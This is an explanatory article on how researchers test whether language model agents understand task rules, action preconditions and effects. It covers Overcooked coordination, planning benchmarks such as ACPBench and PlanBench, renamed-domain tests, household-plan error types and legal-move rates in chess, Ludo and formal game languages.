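# Testing whether language model agents understand the rules, action prerequisites and facts of a task, alone and in teams

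## What it means to understand a task, and why success rates do not show it

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model receives a text description of a situation, replies with an action, receives a description of the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Such agents repair code, operate websites, answer customers and play games. Researchers usually measure them by a success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the goal, or by a score that adds up what it achieved.

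An agent needs several kinds of understanding to succeed. *Task rules* are the goal, the scoring, the permitted actions and any policies stated in the task. A *precondition*, or action prerequisite, is a fact that must hold before the agent can carry out an action. For example, a door must be unlocked before anyone can open it. An *effect* is what an action changes. *World knowledge* covers the facts the agent needs that the rules leave out, whether the model has them from training or the agent discovers them by exploring. The line between rules and world knowledge depends on the prompt. For example, a soup's cooking time is a task rule if the instructions state it, but world knowledge if the agent must learn it by watching a pot.

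### States, actions and a kitchen

Research on automated planning has a standard notation for preconditions and effects, which goes back to a planning program of 1971 named STRIPS. A state is a set of facts, and any fact outside the set counts as false. An action *a* consists of three sets, which *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning* (2017), a survey, writes as pre(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*): the preconditions, the facts that the action makes true and the facts that it makes false. The action is applicable in a state *s* only if all its preconditions hold there, that is, if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Carrying it out gives the new state

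*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state that the earlier ones have produced, and it succeeds if the last state contains the goal.

The cooking game Overcooked-AI is a convenient example. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a simplified version of a commercial video game, for studying how AI agents work with people. Researchers still use it. For example, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports results on the five original kitchens. Two chefs move about a grid that contains onions, plates, pots and a serving counter. They put three onions in a pot, which starts the cooking, and wait 20 time steps. Then they put the soup on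 a plate and carry it to the counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every time step, a chef moves in one of four directions, does nothing, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of it.

For the step between cooking and serving, the players' instructions from HumanCompatibleAI, the group that hosts the game's code, tell people to "bring a dish over and interact with the pot". In planning notation the same step looks like this:

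**fill-plate(chef, pot)**
- preconditions: holding(chef, plate), facing(chef, pot), soup-ready(pot)
- adds: holding(chef, soup), empty(pot)
- deletes: holding(chef, plate), soup-ready(pot)

The fact soup-ready(pot) becomes true 20 steps after the third onion goes in, without any further action by a chef. The basic notation does not represent elapsed time, so a full translation of the game would need to add a way to track it.

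The notation also assumes that the state is known, but a language model agent has only observations of it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models an agent's environment as partially observable. The agent chooses its next action based on its past observations and actions, and its beliefs about the state can be wrong.

### One failed delivery

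Suppose a game ends with a score of zero because the chefs delivered no soup. One chef is standing in front of a pot, holding a plate, and the pot contains two onions. There are at least five possible explanations for this result.

The chef may not have known the recipe and thought that two onions make a soup. It may have known the recipe but not the precondition that soup must be cooked before it is plated, and so spent its last steps trying to fill the plate from a pot that had not cooked anything. It may have known both but lost count of the onions, and so been wrong about the state. It may have had all the facts right but planned badly, fetching the plate first when the onion was more urgent. Or its plan may have been fine except that it relied on the other chef to bring the third onion, and the other chef did not bring it.

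These failures all score zero, but they need different fixes. A clearer recipe in the prompt helps the chef who does not know the recipe, but not the one whose partner is useless.

Playing more games makes the estimated success rate more precise but does not show why an agent fails. Suppose a delivery requires correct rules, a correct picture of the state, a sound plan and a partner who does its share. The probability of success is then the product of four terms, each conditional on the ones before it, and a success rate of 40% gives only that product, not the separate terms. If its partner always does its share, an agent could score 40% by knowing the rules and the state but planning well in only 40% of games, or by planning perfectly but misreading the pot in 60% of them.

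The same ambiguity occurs in ordinary office and programming work. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) note that a report can be missing because the computation was hard or because the agent stopped before saving its result. They collected 1,244 failures from 22 pairings of models and harnesses (the software around the model), including recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, and derived 536 descriptions of distinct errors. A benchmark would have given the same failing score to agents that kept planning a call they never issued and agents that kept researching until the run ended, since neither delivered anything.

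Successes can also mislead. In an open kitchen, one competent chef can make and deliver soup alone while its partner wanders about, and the team can still score well. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, used the planning notation to measure how much each member of an Overcooked team relied on the other's actions. Agents that earlier work had called cooperative because of their high scores showed consistently low interdependence with their human partners. Single agents raise a similar worry. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, point out that on common-sense tasks it is hard to tell a model that plans from one that retrieves a familiar answer from its world knowledge.

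### What a second agent changes

With two agents, whether one agent's preconditions are met can depend on the other's actions. In the Overcooked kitchen named Forced Coordination, a counter separates the chefs, with the onions and plates on one side and the pots and serving area on the other. The chef at the pots must be holding a plate to fill it, and it can get one only after its partner puts one on the counter. Even if the chef knows every rule of the game, it has to wait, ask, or guess what its partner will do next.

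Not every task given to a team requires more than one agent. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (2014) observes that planning methods of the time took the set of agents as given, without first checking whether the problem needed more than one. A team's score is weak evidence of coordination if one agent could have done everything, so some experiments also run a solo baseline, in which one agent does all the work.

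Facts can also be private to one agent. A multi-agent version of STRIPS divides facts and actions into public and private ones. *Partial Disclosure of Private Dependencies in Privacy Preserving Planning* (2021) describes a variant in which an agent knows its own facts and actions and all public facts, but only the public preconditions and effects of other agents' public actions. The agent can therefore rely on a partner's action that appears applicable but has an unmet precondition that only the partner knows about.

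The original Overcooked-AI does not test whether an agent can learn hidden facts from its partner, because both chefs see the whole kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original is inadequate for testing coordination with new partners. Its revised game restricts each chef's view and hides some information, so a chef has to interpret its partner's behaviour to learn what it is missing. A delivery can then also fail because the partner had the missing fact but did not convey it.

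An agent's success also depends on its partner. In *self-play*, copies of one model work together, while in *cross-play* an agent works with an unfamiliar partner. Copies can settle into habits that suit each other but make no sense to other partners. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with a program that imitated human players.

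*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) compared how agents play Hanabi with copies of themselves and with unfamiliar partners. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and the maximum score is 25. An agent trained for the game by self-play averaged 23.66 points with a copy of itself, and 11.33 and 8.00 with two unfamiliar partners. GPT-4-turbo, a language model from early 2024 with no special training for Hanabi, averaged 13.66 with a copy of itself, and 15.00 and 12.00 with the same two partners. These are averages over three games, so the small differences mean little, but the trained agent's large drop is hard to attribute to chance.

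An agent's score can also drop in cross-play because its partner is weak. In Forced Coordination, GPT-4-turbo scored 180 with a copy of itself. With a partner that imitated humans, it scored 120 from one side of the counter and 80 from the other, though Agashe and colleagues ran only one game from each side. Carroll and colleagues had already reported that their imitation players were noticeably weaker in that kitchen than in most of the others. To account for this, they trained another agent with the partner that the test would use. Its score shows roughly how well any agent can do with that partner, so the other agents can be compared with it.

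### What the harness adds and takes away

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures, one that builds the text the model receives, one that executes the model's actions and updates the state, and one that ends the episode. By this definition, an agent is a model combined with a harness, and every score belongs to the combination. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 under two different harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

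Whether the prompt contains the rules directly affects what a test can show about understanding. In Agashe and colleagues' version of Overcooked, the prompt gives the rules, the distance to every object, the number of onions in each pot and the condition of the soup. The agent has little need to remember the recipe or keep count, so two of the five explanations for the failed delivery become much less likely. Other tests leave the rules out, and one of them, ALEM, measures how much agents improve when the prompt includes them.

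A *legal-action list* goes further by giving the agent the actions it can currently take. The same Overcooked harness ends each description with one. A chef holding an onion can put it in a pot or on a counter, wait, or move away. Filling a plate is not on the list, so the agent never has to work out that it is impossible. The agent can still choose badly, so a good score is evidence that it chooses well among possible actions, but very little evidence that it understands preconditions.

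An *action validator* is a program that checks each action after the model proposes it and rejects impossible ones, often with an error message and a chance to retry. Validators differ in how much help they give. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess harness that shows no list of legal moves. After an illegal move it reports only that the move is invalid, and a model that fails four times in one turn loses the game. *LLM CHESS* (2025) lets the model request the list of legal moves before it plays. In Game Arena's poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check or a fold, so a mistake about the rules is scored as if it were timid play.

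In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a 2025 model, in a Kaggle chess competition. They had the same model write validators for a collection of text games and correct its code using feedback on which moves the game had refused. They removed lists of available moves from the games' text so that the code could not just copy them. On 16 one-player games, the validator raised the average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, above the 0.707 that the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro got unaided. The same model chose the moves with and without the validator, so part of what had looked like weak play was a failure to keep to the rules, although the model's reliance on feedback means that it did not know all of those rules at the outset.

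### Four ways to tell the causes apart

The simplest method is to ask direct questions. A researcher stops the game and asks the agent playing the chef how many onions a soup needs, and then how many are in the pot. Agashe and colleagues ask questions like these, such as how many more onions a pot needs when its description already lists three out of three. Separate questions about the recipe and the pot can distinguish ignorance of the rules from a wrong belief about the state. Correct answers do not establish that the agent uses these facts during play, when nobody is prompting it.

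A test can count the invalid actions an agent attempts during play, but only if the harness allows such attempts. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues track how often a chess model has to retry, though their count mixes illegal moves with badly formatted ones. For agents that use software tools, *From Evidence to Action* (2026) defines a "premature action rate". It covers only episodes in which the agent attempts a consequential action, and gives the share in which the first such attempt comes before the required investigation is complete. This restriction is sensible, because otherwise an agent that never did anything would look careful. But a count of errors does not show why the agent made them. A chef who tries to fill a plate from an uncooked pot may not know that the food must be cooked first, or may wrongly believe that it already is.

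A third method removes or automates one part of the task and measures how the score changes. If the chef delivers soup once a reliable script plays its partner, the old partner was probably an obstacle. Lou and colleagues' validator, which automates the check for legality, is an experiment of this type. However, removing one part can make others easier. A list of legal actions, for instance, also reminds the agent of what it could do, so some of the gain may come from better planning.

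Finally, researchers can read the *trace*, the full record of a run's messages, visible reasoning, actions and results. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures by whether they appear in the reasoning, the flow of control or the action. One category covers agents whose action contradicts their own reasoning, which a success rate cannot reveal. If our chef wrote "the pot is full" just before fetching the plate, that strongly suggests a wrong belief about the state.

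An explanation drawn from a single trace is a hypothesis, because the error may be specific to that task. Huang and colleagues test such explanations by running the same agent on new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, the data or the output format. With at least three new tasks, they attribute the error to the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of them, and to the original task if it never recurs. They count anything in between as weak evidence. For the chef, this would mean running it in several new kitchens, perhaps with a different soup, to see whether it again brings a plate to a half-filled pot.

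## Planning benchmarks that ask which actions are possible

Testing a model on preconditions and effects requires an answer key. For office work, someone would have to write the key by hand and could easily get it wrong. Formal planning domains make the key much easier to produce, because a program can work out from the domain's definition which actions are possible in a state and what each one would change.

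Researchers usually write these definitions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. A task file lists the specific objects, the initial state and the goal. To make a yes-or-no question, a program sorts the actions by whether their preconditions hold in the current state, then picks one and uses it to fill in an English template. The answer key can be wrong only if the domain file or the template is wrong.

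*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) contains questions of this kind for 13 domains, including block stacking, parcel delivery, satellites and household chores. Five researchers wrote the question templates after finding that those written by language models were unreliable. To get a variety of states, the team collected those that occur along 1,000 plans for each problem and then took random steps from them, so the questions also cover situations that a sensible plan might never reach.

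### From a state to an answer

One of Kokel and colleagues' sample prompts describes a ferry that carries cars between two locations, l0 and l1, one car at a time. The ferry is at l0 with car c1 on board, and car c0 is also at l0. In planning notation, the state is

*s* = {ferry-at(l0), on(c1), at(c0, l0)}.

The domain has three kinds of action:

- **sail(from, to)** requires ferry-at(from)
- **board(car, place)** requires at(car, place), ferry-at(place) and empty-ferry
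- **debark(car, place)** requires on(car) and ferry-at(place)

*Applicability* is the question of whether an action is possible now. With two cars and two places, there are ten actions to consider: two crossings, four boardings and four debarkings. Only sail(l0, l1) and debark(c1, l0) are possible. The sample question is whether the ferry can sail from l1 to l0. It cannot, because it is not at l1. A question about boarding c0 at l0 is more likely to mislead a model. The action looks possible because the car and the ferry are in the same place, but the ferry is full.

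*Progression* is the question of what is true afterwards. If c1 leaves the ferry at l0, the action deletes on(c1) and adds at(c1, l0) and empty-ferry, which gives

*s*′ = {ferry-at(l0), at(c0, l0), at(c1, l0), empty-ferry}.

The question generator draws on four groups of facts. When c1 leaves the ferry, for example, the groups are facts that stay true (c0 is at l0), become true (the ferry is empty), become false (c1 is on board) and stay false (c0 is at l1). c0 can then board. A model that tracks only the facts an action makes true would wrongly treat c1 as still on the ferry.

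ACPBench's other five tasks require reasoning beyond a single step. *Reachability* concerns whether facts can ever become true. For example, the ferry can never be empty and carrying a car at the same time. *Action reachability* concerns whether an action's preconditions can ever all hold at once. In *validation*, the model has to say whether a sequence of actions contains a nonsensical action, fails because a precondition is unmet, runs without reaching the goal, or succeeds. *Justification* concerns unnecessary actions, such as sailing to l1 and straight back. *Landmarks* are facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan. For example, if c0 has to get to l1, it must be on the ferry at some point.

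ActionReasoningBench, a related benchmark, has six kinds of question: tracking single facts, tracking whole states, judging whether actions can be carried out, identifying their effects, answering numerical questions, and combining these tasks. It also covers indirect effects, which follow from an action but are not listed among its direct results. Many of its questions concern sequences of actions, which are closer to what an agent has to do, but Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) object in *ACPBench Hard* that sequences make the source of an error harder to locate. They also object that ActionReasoningBench uses a language model to mark open-ended answers, which loses some of the certainty that a formal domain provides.

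### Scores from 2023 and 2024

PlanBench asks models both to write whole plans and to answer questions about actions. Most of its early results come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build stacks. The prompt states all the rules, including that the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 problems and correctly predicted the state after a sequence of actions 31.8% of the time. When it had to judge whether a plan would work, and name an unmet condition if not, it was right 58.6% of the time. InstructGPT-3, an older model, scored 6.8%, 0.6% and 12% on the same three tests.

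Valmeekam and colleagues then graded GPT-4's plans more leniently. In one version they ignored all preconditions, so any action could run at any time. In another they ignored any effect that makes a fact false. Many plans still failed when they ignored both. Broken preconditions therefore cannot have been the only problem, since some plans lacked actions needed to reach the goal, regardless of order.

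Models of 2024 scored much better on ACPBench's narrower questions. GPT-4o correctly answered 97% of yes-or-no questions about applicability and 89% of four-option ones. For progression, it scored 95% on yes-or-no questions and 90% on four-option ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), scored 95% on four-option applicability questions and 96% on four-option progression questions. But GPT-4o scored only 54% on four-option validation questions, and 57.5% on yes-or-no questions about action reachability, where guessing would give 50%. Judging by these scores, the leading models of 2024 could mostly identify which actions were possible, and had trouble only with questions that required looking several steps ahead.

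### Listing every possible action

The successor, ACPBench Hard, removes the answer options. It has 1,040 questions and adds an eighth task, naming a next action that brings the goal closer. For applicability, the model has to list every action that is possible in the state, and it gets no credit if it misses one or includes one that isn't possible. GPT-4o's score fell to 25% and o1-preview's to 44%.

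Some of this fall occurs because more candidate actions mean more chances for error. A model that judged each candidate correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right about 60% of the time with ten candidates, but only 21% of the time with 30. When Kokel and colleagues gave partial credit for incomplete lists that contained no invented actions, o1-preview's score rose to 57%, so incomplete lists account for only part of the shortfall.

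The experiment also limited most models to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of output, which is tight for a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1. R1 scored 5% on applicability, while DeepSeek V3, an ordinary language model from the same company, scored 21%. It seems more likely that R1 often ran out of tokens than that it understood preconditions less well.

Other errors had little to do with understanding actions. In the validation task, the model must give the position of the first impossible action in a plan. o1-preview scored only 26%, compared with 78% for the smaller o1-mini, but 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by one. In many of these cases, it had probably found the right action and miscounted. Its mistakes in progression, where it scored 89%, look more like real misunderstandings. For example, it did not account for a rover's camera losing its calibration after taking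 a picture, and it treated transmitting data about a rock as emptying the rover's sample store.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) ran the same questions on newer open-weight models. Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode on, scored 39% on listing the applicable actions, 76% on progression, 93% on finding the first impossible action and 7% on action reachability. The study did not include the leading proprietary models, which are much larger, so these scores are weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 can do.

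The format mattered as much as in the earlier results. Averaged over the models, accuracy on applicability was 16% when they had to write the list and about 82% on yes-or-no questions. Huang and colleagues looked for an explanation by fitting statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best compromise between fit and simplicity had two abilities, with

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂).

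Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's demands on each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. The researchers interpret θ₁ as judging single actions and their immediate results, and θ₂ as exploring the many states that could follow. Larger models and longer reasoning improved θ₁ but hardly changed θ₂. Listing all applicable actions placed high demands on both abilities, so a model may score low on it because it struggles to search exhaustively, even if it can check any single action it considers.

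A model may also answer wrongly even when it has the relevant information. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a candidate answer was valid. On progression, the classifier was right 88% of the time, and in 45% of cases it was right while the model's own judgement was wrong.

### The same rules without the familiar words

Blocksworld prompts use words such as "pick up", "stack" and "table", so a model could get many answers right from world knowledge while making little use of the stated rules. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic and changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and stacking it becomes "overcome". An empty hand is "harmony", and a block that is on top of another "craves" it. Under the renamed rules, "attack"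 requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", and produces "pain". A second version replaces the words with random strings of characters. Renaming doesn't affect conventional planning programs, because they don't use the meanings of names.

GPT-4's score fell from 34.3% to 4.3% with the misleading words and to 2% with the random strings. The first reasoning models did far better, but renaming still lowered their scores considerably. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1 solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld problems and about half of the renamed ones. With random strings, o1-preview solved 37.3% in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024).

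By 2025 those problems had become too easy to tell the best models apart. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. They also made renamed versions, replacing all the names with random strings. The models had no tools.

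| Model | Problems | Familiar names | Renamed | Test by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 600 in Blocksworld | 34.3% | 4.3% | Valmeekam and colleagues |
| o1 (2024) | 600 in Blocksworld | 97.8% | 52.8% | *Planning in Strawberry Fields* |
| o1-preview (2024) | 200 in Logistics | 94% | 52% | *Planning in Strawberry Fields* |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 360 in eight domains | 43.6% | 25.8% | Corrêa and colleagues |
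| GPT-5 (2025) | 360 in eight domains | 56.9% | 42.2% | Corrêa and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 360 in eight domains | 68.1% | 64.2% | Corrêa and colleagues |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems with familiar names, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with 30 minutes per problem. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Random names remove the associations that words like "stack" carry, so the model must have been working largely from the stated preconditions and effects.

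Recognising familiar puzzles under their new names does not explain why Gemini's total fell so little. Its visible reasoning shows that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and two other domains from their structure alone, and its total in those four fell by seven. It never identified the remaining four domains, and its total there also fell by seven, from 141 to 134.

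A large drop in score is harder to interpret than a small one. The model may have relied on world knowledge instead of the rules, but meaningless names are also harder to keep track of. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536. It may have lost some points because of that extra effort, even if it had read the rules correctly.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5.4 alone solved 49% of PlanBench's ordinary Logistics problems and 7% of a renamed version. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the descriptions into PDDL for a conventional planner, with up to four rounds of generation and repair, the combination solved 100% of both. GPT-5.4 could evidently extract the rules from the renamed text, at least with some feedback on its translation, so most of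 its failures when working alone must have come from finding a plan.

GPT-5.4's scores without a planner need some caution. A smaller language model graded the answers, and its results for the PlanBench domains varied by 6 to 10 percentage points when it graded the same answers three times. In the same study, Gemini-3-flash without a planner solved about 97% of both the ordinary and the renamed Logistics problems. Since the older GPT-5 did well on Corrêa and colleagues' much harder problems, GPT-5.4's 7% may have a lot to do with how the experiment ran the model.

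### Naming the error in a household plan

Renaming removes world knowledge on purpose, but an agent in a kitchen needs it. The *Embodied Agent Interface*, a benchmark that Manling Li and colleagues published in 2024, uses two simulated household environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. It divides the agent's work into four modules, which researchers can test separately:

- **Goal interpretation:** the model turns an instruction in ordinary language into facts that must hold at the end.
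- **Subgoal decomposition:** it breaks the goal down into intermediate states.
- **Action sequencing:** it writes the actions that lead to the goal.
- **Transition modelling:** it writes the preconditions and effects of the actions themselves.

The benchmark also classifies errors in plans. Suppose the task is to take milk out of a closed fridge. If the plan never opens the fridge, it has a *missing step*. If it opens the fridge only after reaching for the milk, the steps are in the *wrong order*. An *affordance error* is an attempt to use an object in a way it does not allow, such as opening a table. Opening a fridge that is already open is an *additional step*. Separate classes cover output that the program cannot parse, actions or objects that do not exist, and actions with the wrong number of objects. A plan can avoid all of these errors and still not achieve the goal.

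These classes describe symptoms more than causes. For example, models repeatedly planned for a seated character to walk without first standing up. A model may not have known that the simulator required standing, or it may have overlooked that the character was sitting. Transition modelling helps to distinguish these explanations by asking the model for the preconditions of walking. If the model writes "must be standing" but leaves that step out of its plans, it probably didn't omit the step because it was unaware of the precondition.

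### From correct answers to correct actions

An agent could score high on these questions and still make frequent precondition errors during a long run, when nobody describes the state to it or reminds it to check an action.

Longer tasks are much harder to complete without an invalid action, even if the error rate per step stays the same. An agent that chooses a valid action 99% of the time will get through 50 steps without an invalid action about 61% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it cannot retry. At 95% per step, the figure is about 8%. Agents with an action validator can recover from many such errors, but each reported error still uses up a step, and some actions cannot be undone.

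La Malfa and colleagues found that models can fail on long tasks even when the rules are simple. GPT-5 solved 34% of Sokoban levels in which the player pushes a box along a corridor of length 90 to 100, although models do very well on shorter corridors with the same rules. Failures at this length probably come from models losing count or losing track of positions, which a question about a single push would not detect.

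There is also more direct evidence that a model can learn to answer the questions without getting much better at planning. Kokel and colleagues trained a small model, Granite 8B, on ACPBench questions from eight domains, including Blocksworld and Logistics. Its average accuracy on new questions from those domains rose from 51% to 96% in the yes-or-no format, and from 20% to 93% with four options. On PlanBench, where the model had to write plans, its score rose from 24 to 44 in Blocksworld, but only from 14 to 15 in Logistics. They do not specify whether these scores are percentages or numbers of problems solved, but either way the training had almost no effect on planning in Logistics.

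A low score doesn't reliably predict poor performance either, because an agent needs only one good action at a time and can do well without being able to list all the possible ones. So Qwen3.5-27B's 39% on listing applicable actions probably understates how well it would avoid impossible ones. Spotting the first impossible action in a plan, on which it scored 93%, is closer to the skill that a long run requires.

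Whole plans are better evidence than single questions, because the preconditions of every action must hold when that action is taken. Several of the valid plans that Corrêa and colleagues collected have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for a domain about operating a lift. Recent models can clearly satisfy preconditions over long sequences when they receive a complete description of the initial state, actions always have their stated effects, and nothing else in the world changes. The model can also revise a plan in its reasoning before committing to it. An agent that acts while it plans must also detect when the world differs from what it predicted.

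Kokel and colleagues cite a 2024 travel-planning test of GPT-4 Turbo. In more than 30% of its failed plans, the model kept repeating an invalid action even after feedback from the environment that it was invalid.

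## Board and card games: legal moves and use of the rules

In a board game, a program can check every move an agent proposes against the rules. The *illegal-move rate* is the share of an agent's decisions in which it proposes a forbidden move. Such a move has an unmet precondition, so the rate measures roughly what the planning benchmarks measure, but during play instead of through questions. The rate also depends little on how well the agent plays, since a beginner can lose every game without making an illegal move.

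The illegal-move rate is easy to distort. Some harnesses count badly formatted moves as illegal. Retries hide errors unevenly. If a model forfeits after three illegal proposals in a row and its errors are independent, it will forfeit about 4% of 40-move games when 10% of its proposals are illegal, and about 67% when 30% are. Giving the model a list of legal actions also lowers the rate. A model that saw many chess games in training may play legal moves from habit, at least in common positions, without using the rules.

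### Chess against a random opponent

*LLM CHESS* tests more than 50 models, released between 2023 and early 2025, in 30 games each against an opponent that picks its legal moves at random. On its turn, a model can ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It gets three attempts to give a usable reply and ten exchanges to make its move. If it exceeds either limit, it loses the game for what the benchmark calls an instruction-following error.

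Instruction-following errors ended 71.9% of games for the 29 ordinary language models that scored above zero, and 24.4% for the 15 reasoning models. The reasoning models won 45.4% of their games, and the ordinary models won 0.7%. These averages exclude another 35 models that lost every game through such errors.

Of the individual mistakes, 62.1% were replies in which the program could not find an action and 37.9% were illegal moves, so the 71.9% figure is not a measure of how badly models know the rules of chess. A model can also lose without proposing an illegal move. Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games by using up its ten exchanges, which typically happens when a model keeps asking for the board and the list of moves.

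A further experiment suggests that trouble with the format hid some models' ability to play chess. DeepSeek-R1 finished only 62.4% of its games without such an interruption and scored 32.3%, counting a draw as half a win. The researchers then passed its suggestions, and those of two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, to another GPT-4.1 model that wrote the final reply. This group finished every game and scored 62.9%. Groups made up only of GPT-4.1-mini also finished their games but won none, so the better chess probably came from R1. But the model that wrote the reply could also have replaced an illegal suggestion with a legal one, so fixing the format may not explain the whole gain.

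The list of legal moves helped some models much more than others. Without it, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, and o4-mini's fell from 95.0% to 86.7%, both at low reasoning effort. With 30 games per setting, o4-mini's drop is two and a half games and could easily be chance. These comparisons use a notation that records castling rights, which the benchmark's usual picture of the board omits. With the usual picture and the list, o4-mini scored only 73.3%, so using that score as the baseline would make it look as if removing the list helped.

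Even in this test, some models made legal moves without getting closer to winning. Qwen2.5-Max lost no games through instruction-following errors but also won none. It drew 29 of 30 games against a random player by reaching the 100-move limit.

### Ludo without a list of moves

*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) removed the list altogether. Ludo is a race in which each player has four pieces and moves one of them by the number on a die. A piece needs a six to leave its base and an exact roll to reach its final square. The prompt states these rules and the position of every piece, and the model replies with the number of the piece to move. An unreadable reply counts as an illegal move. The benchmark has 480 positions, grouped by the type of decision they require. Jain and Kumar tested six models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025.

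| Model | Average of 11 situations | A piece would overshoot the finish | One of the player's own pieces is in the way | A six: new piece or old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% | 43% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8% | 8% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39% | 55% | 28% | 0% |

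Qwen-Plus averaged 4% illegal moves, but it made almost none except when a roll would take a piece past its final square, where it failed 43% of the time. With only 40 such positions, its true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 58%, which is still far above its rate elsewhere. The prompt includes an explicit rule against overshooting. The model may have failed to apply this rule, or it may have applied it but got the sum wrong. For example, if the final square is 63, it has to work out that a piece on 61 cannot move four squares.

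A model's preferences also affect how often it breaks a rule. When DeepSeek-Chat had to choose between finishing a piece and capturing an opponent's, it always captured. A model that rarely moves pieces that are near the finish will rarely overshoot, whether or not it knows the rule, so DeepSeek-Chat's 0% overshoot rate is only modest evidence that it knows the rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 0% is stronger evidence, because that model chose to finish 88% of the time and so was more likely to overshoot if it didn't know the rule.

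The illegal-move rate also depends on how many of the options are legal. Qwen-2.5-7B made illegal moves 39% of the time on average, but none in the three situations where it rolled a six and could bring out a new piece. Jain and Kumar suggest that these decisions are simpler. A random choice may also be more likely to be legal in these situations. If two of a player's four pieces are in the base and the player rolls a five, choosing a piece at random will be illegal at least half the time. With a six, all four may be able to move. An illegal-move rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rate for random choices in the same positions.

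Jain and Kumar also compared the models' choices with those of a program that searches two moves ahead. Each of the six models agreed with it only 40–46% of the time, including the two that almost never broke a rule. Those two also often disagreed with each other. In the positions that test what to do with a six, DeepSeek-Chat brought out a new piece 88% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku only 5%. The search program always brought one out. The program is an imperfect standard, since it won only 59% of its games against a simple program that looks one move ahead, but two models that choose so differently are unlikely both to be playing well.

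### Games defined in formal logic

The rules of Ludo and chess were probably in the models' training data. General game playing, a field of research on programs that learn a game's rules only just before playing it, can reduce this problem. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in the field's Game Description Language. In this language, "legal" rules specify when a player may take an action, and "next" rules specify which facts will be true afterwards. Unlike in STRIPS, a fact becomes false unless a "next" rule derives it again.

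The models had four tasks:

- **Next state:** given a state and a move, write the state that follows.
- **Legal actions:** given a state, list every action that each player may take.
- **Several moves:** given a sequence of moves from the start of the game, write the final state.
- **Own moves:** choose a legal sequence of moves from the start, and write the final state.

A simulator supplied the correct answers. The table shows how often each model's answer was exactly right. The last two columns are for sequences of five moves.

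| Model | Next state | Legal actions | Five given moves | Five own moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

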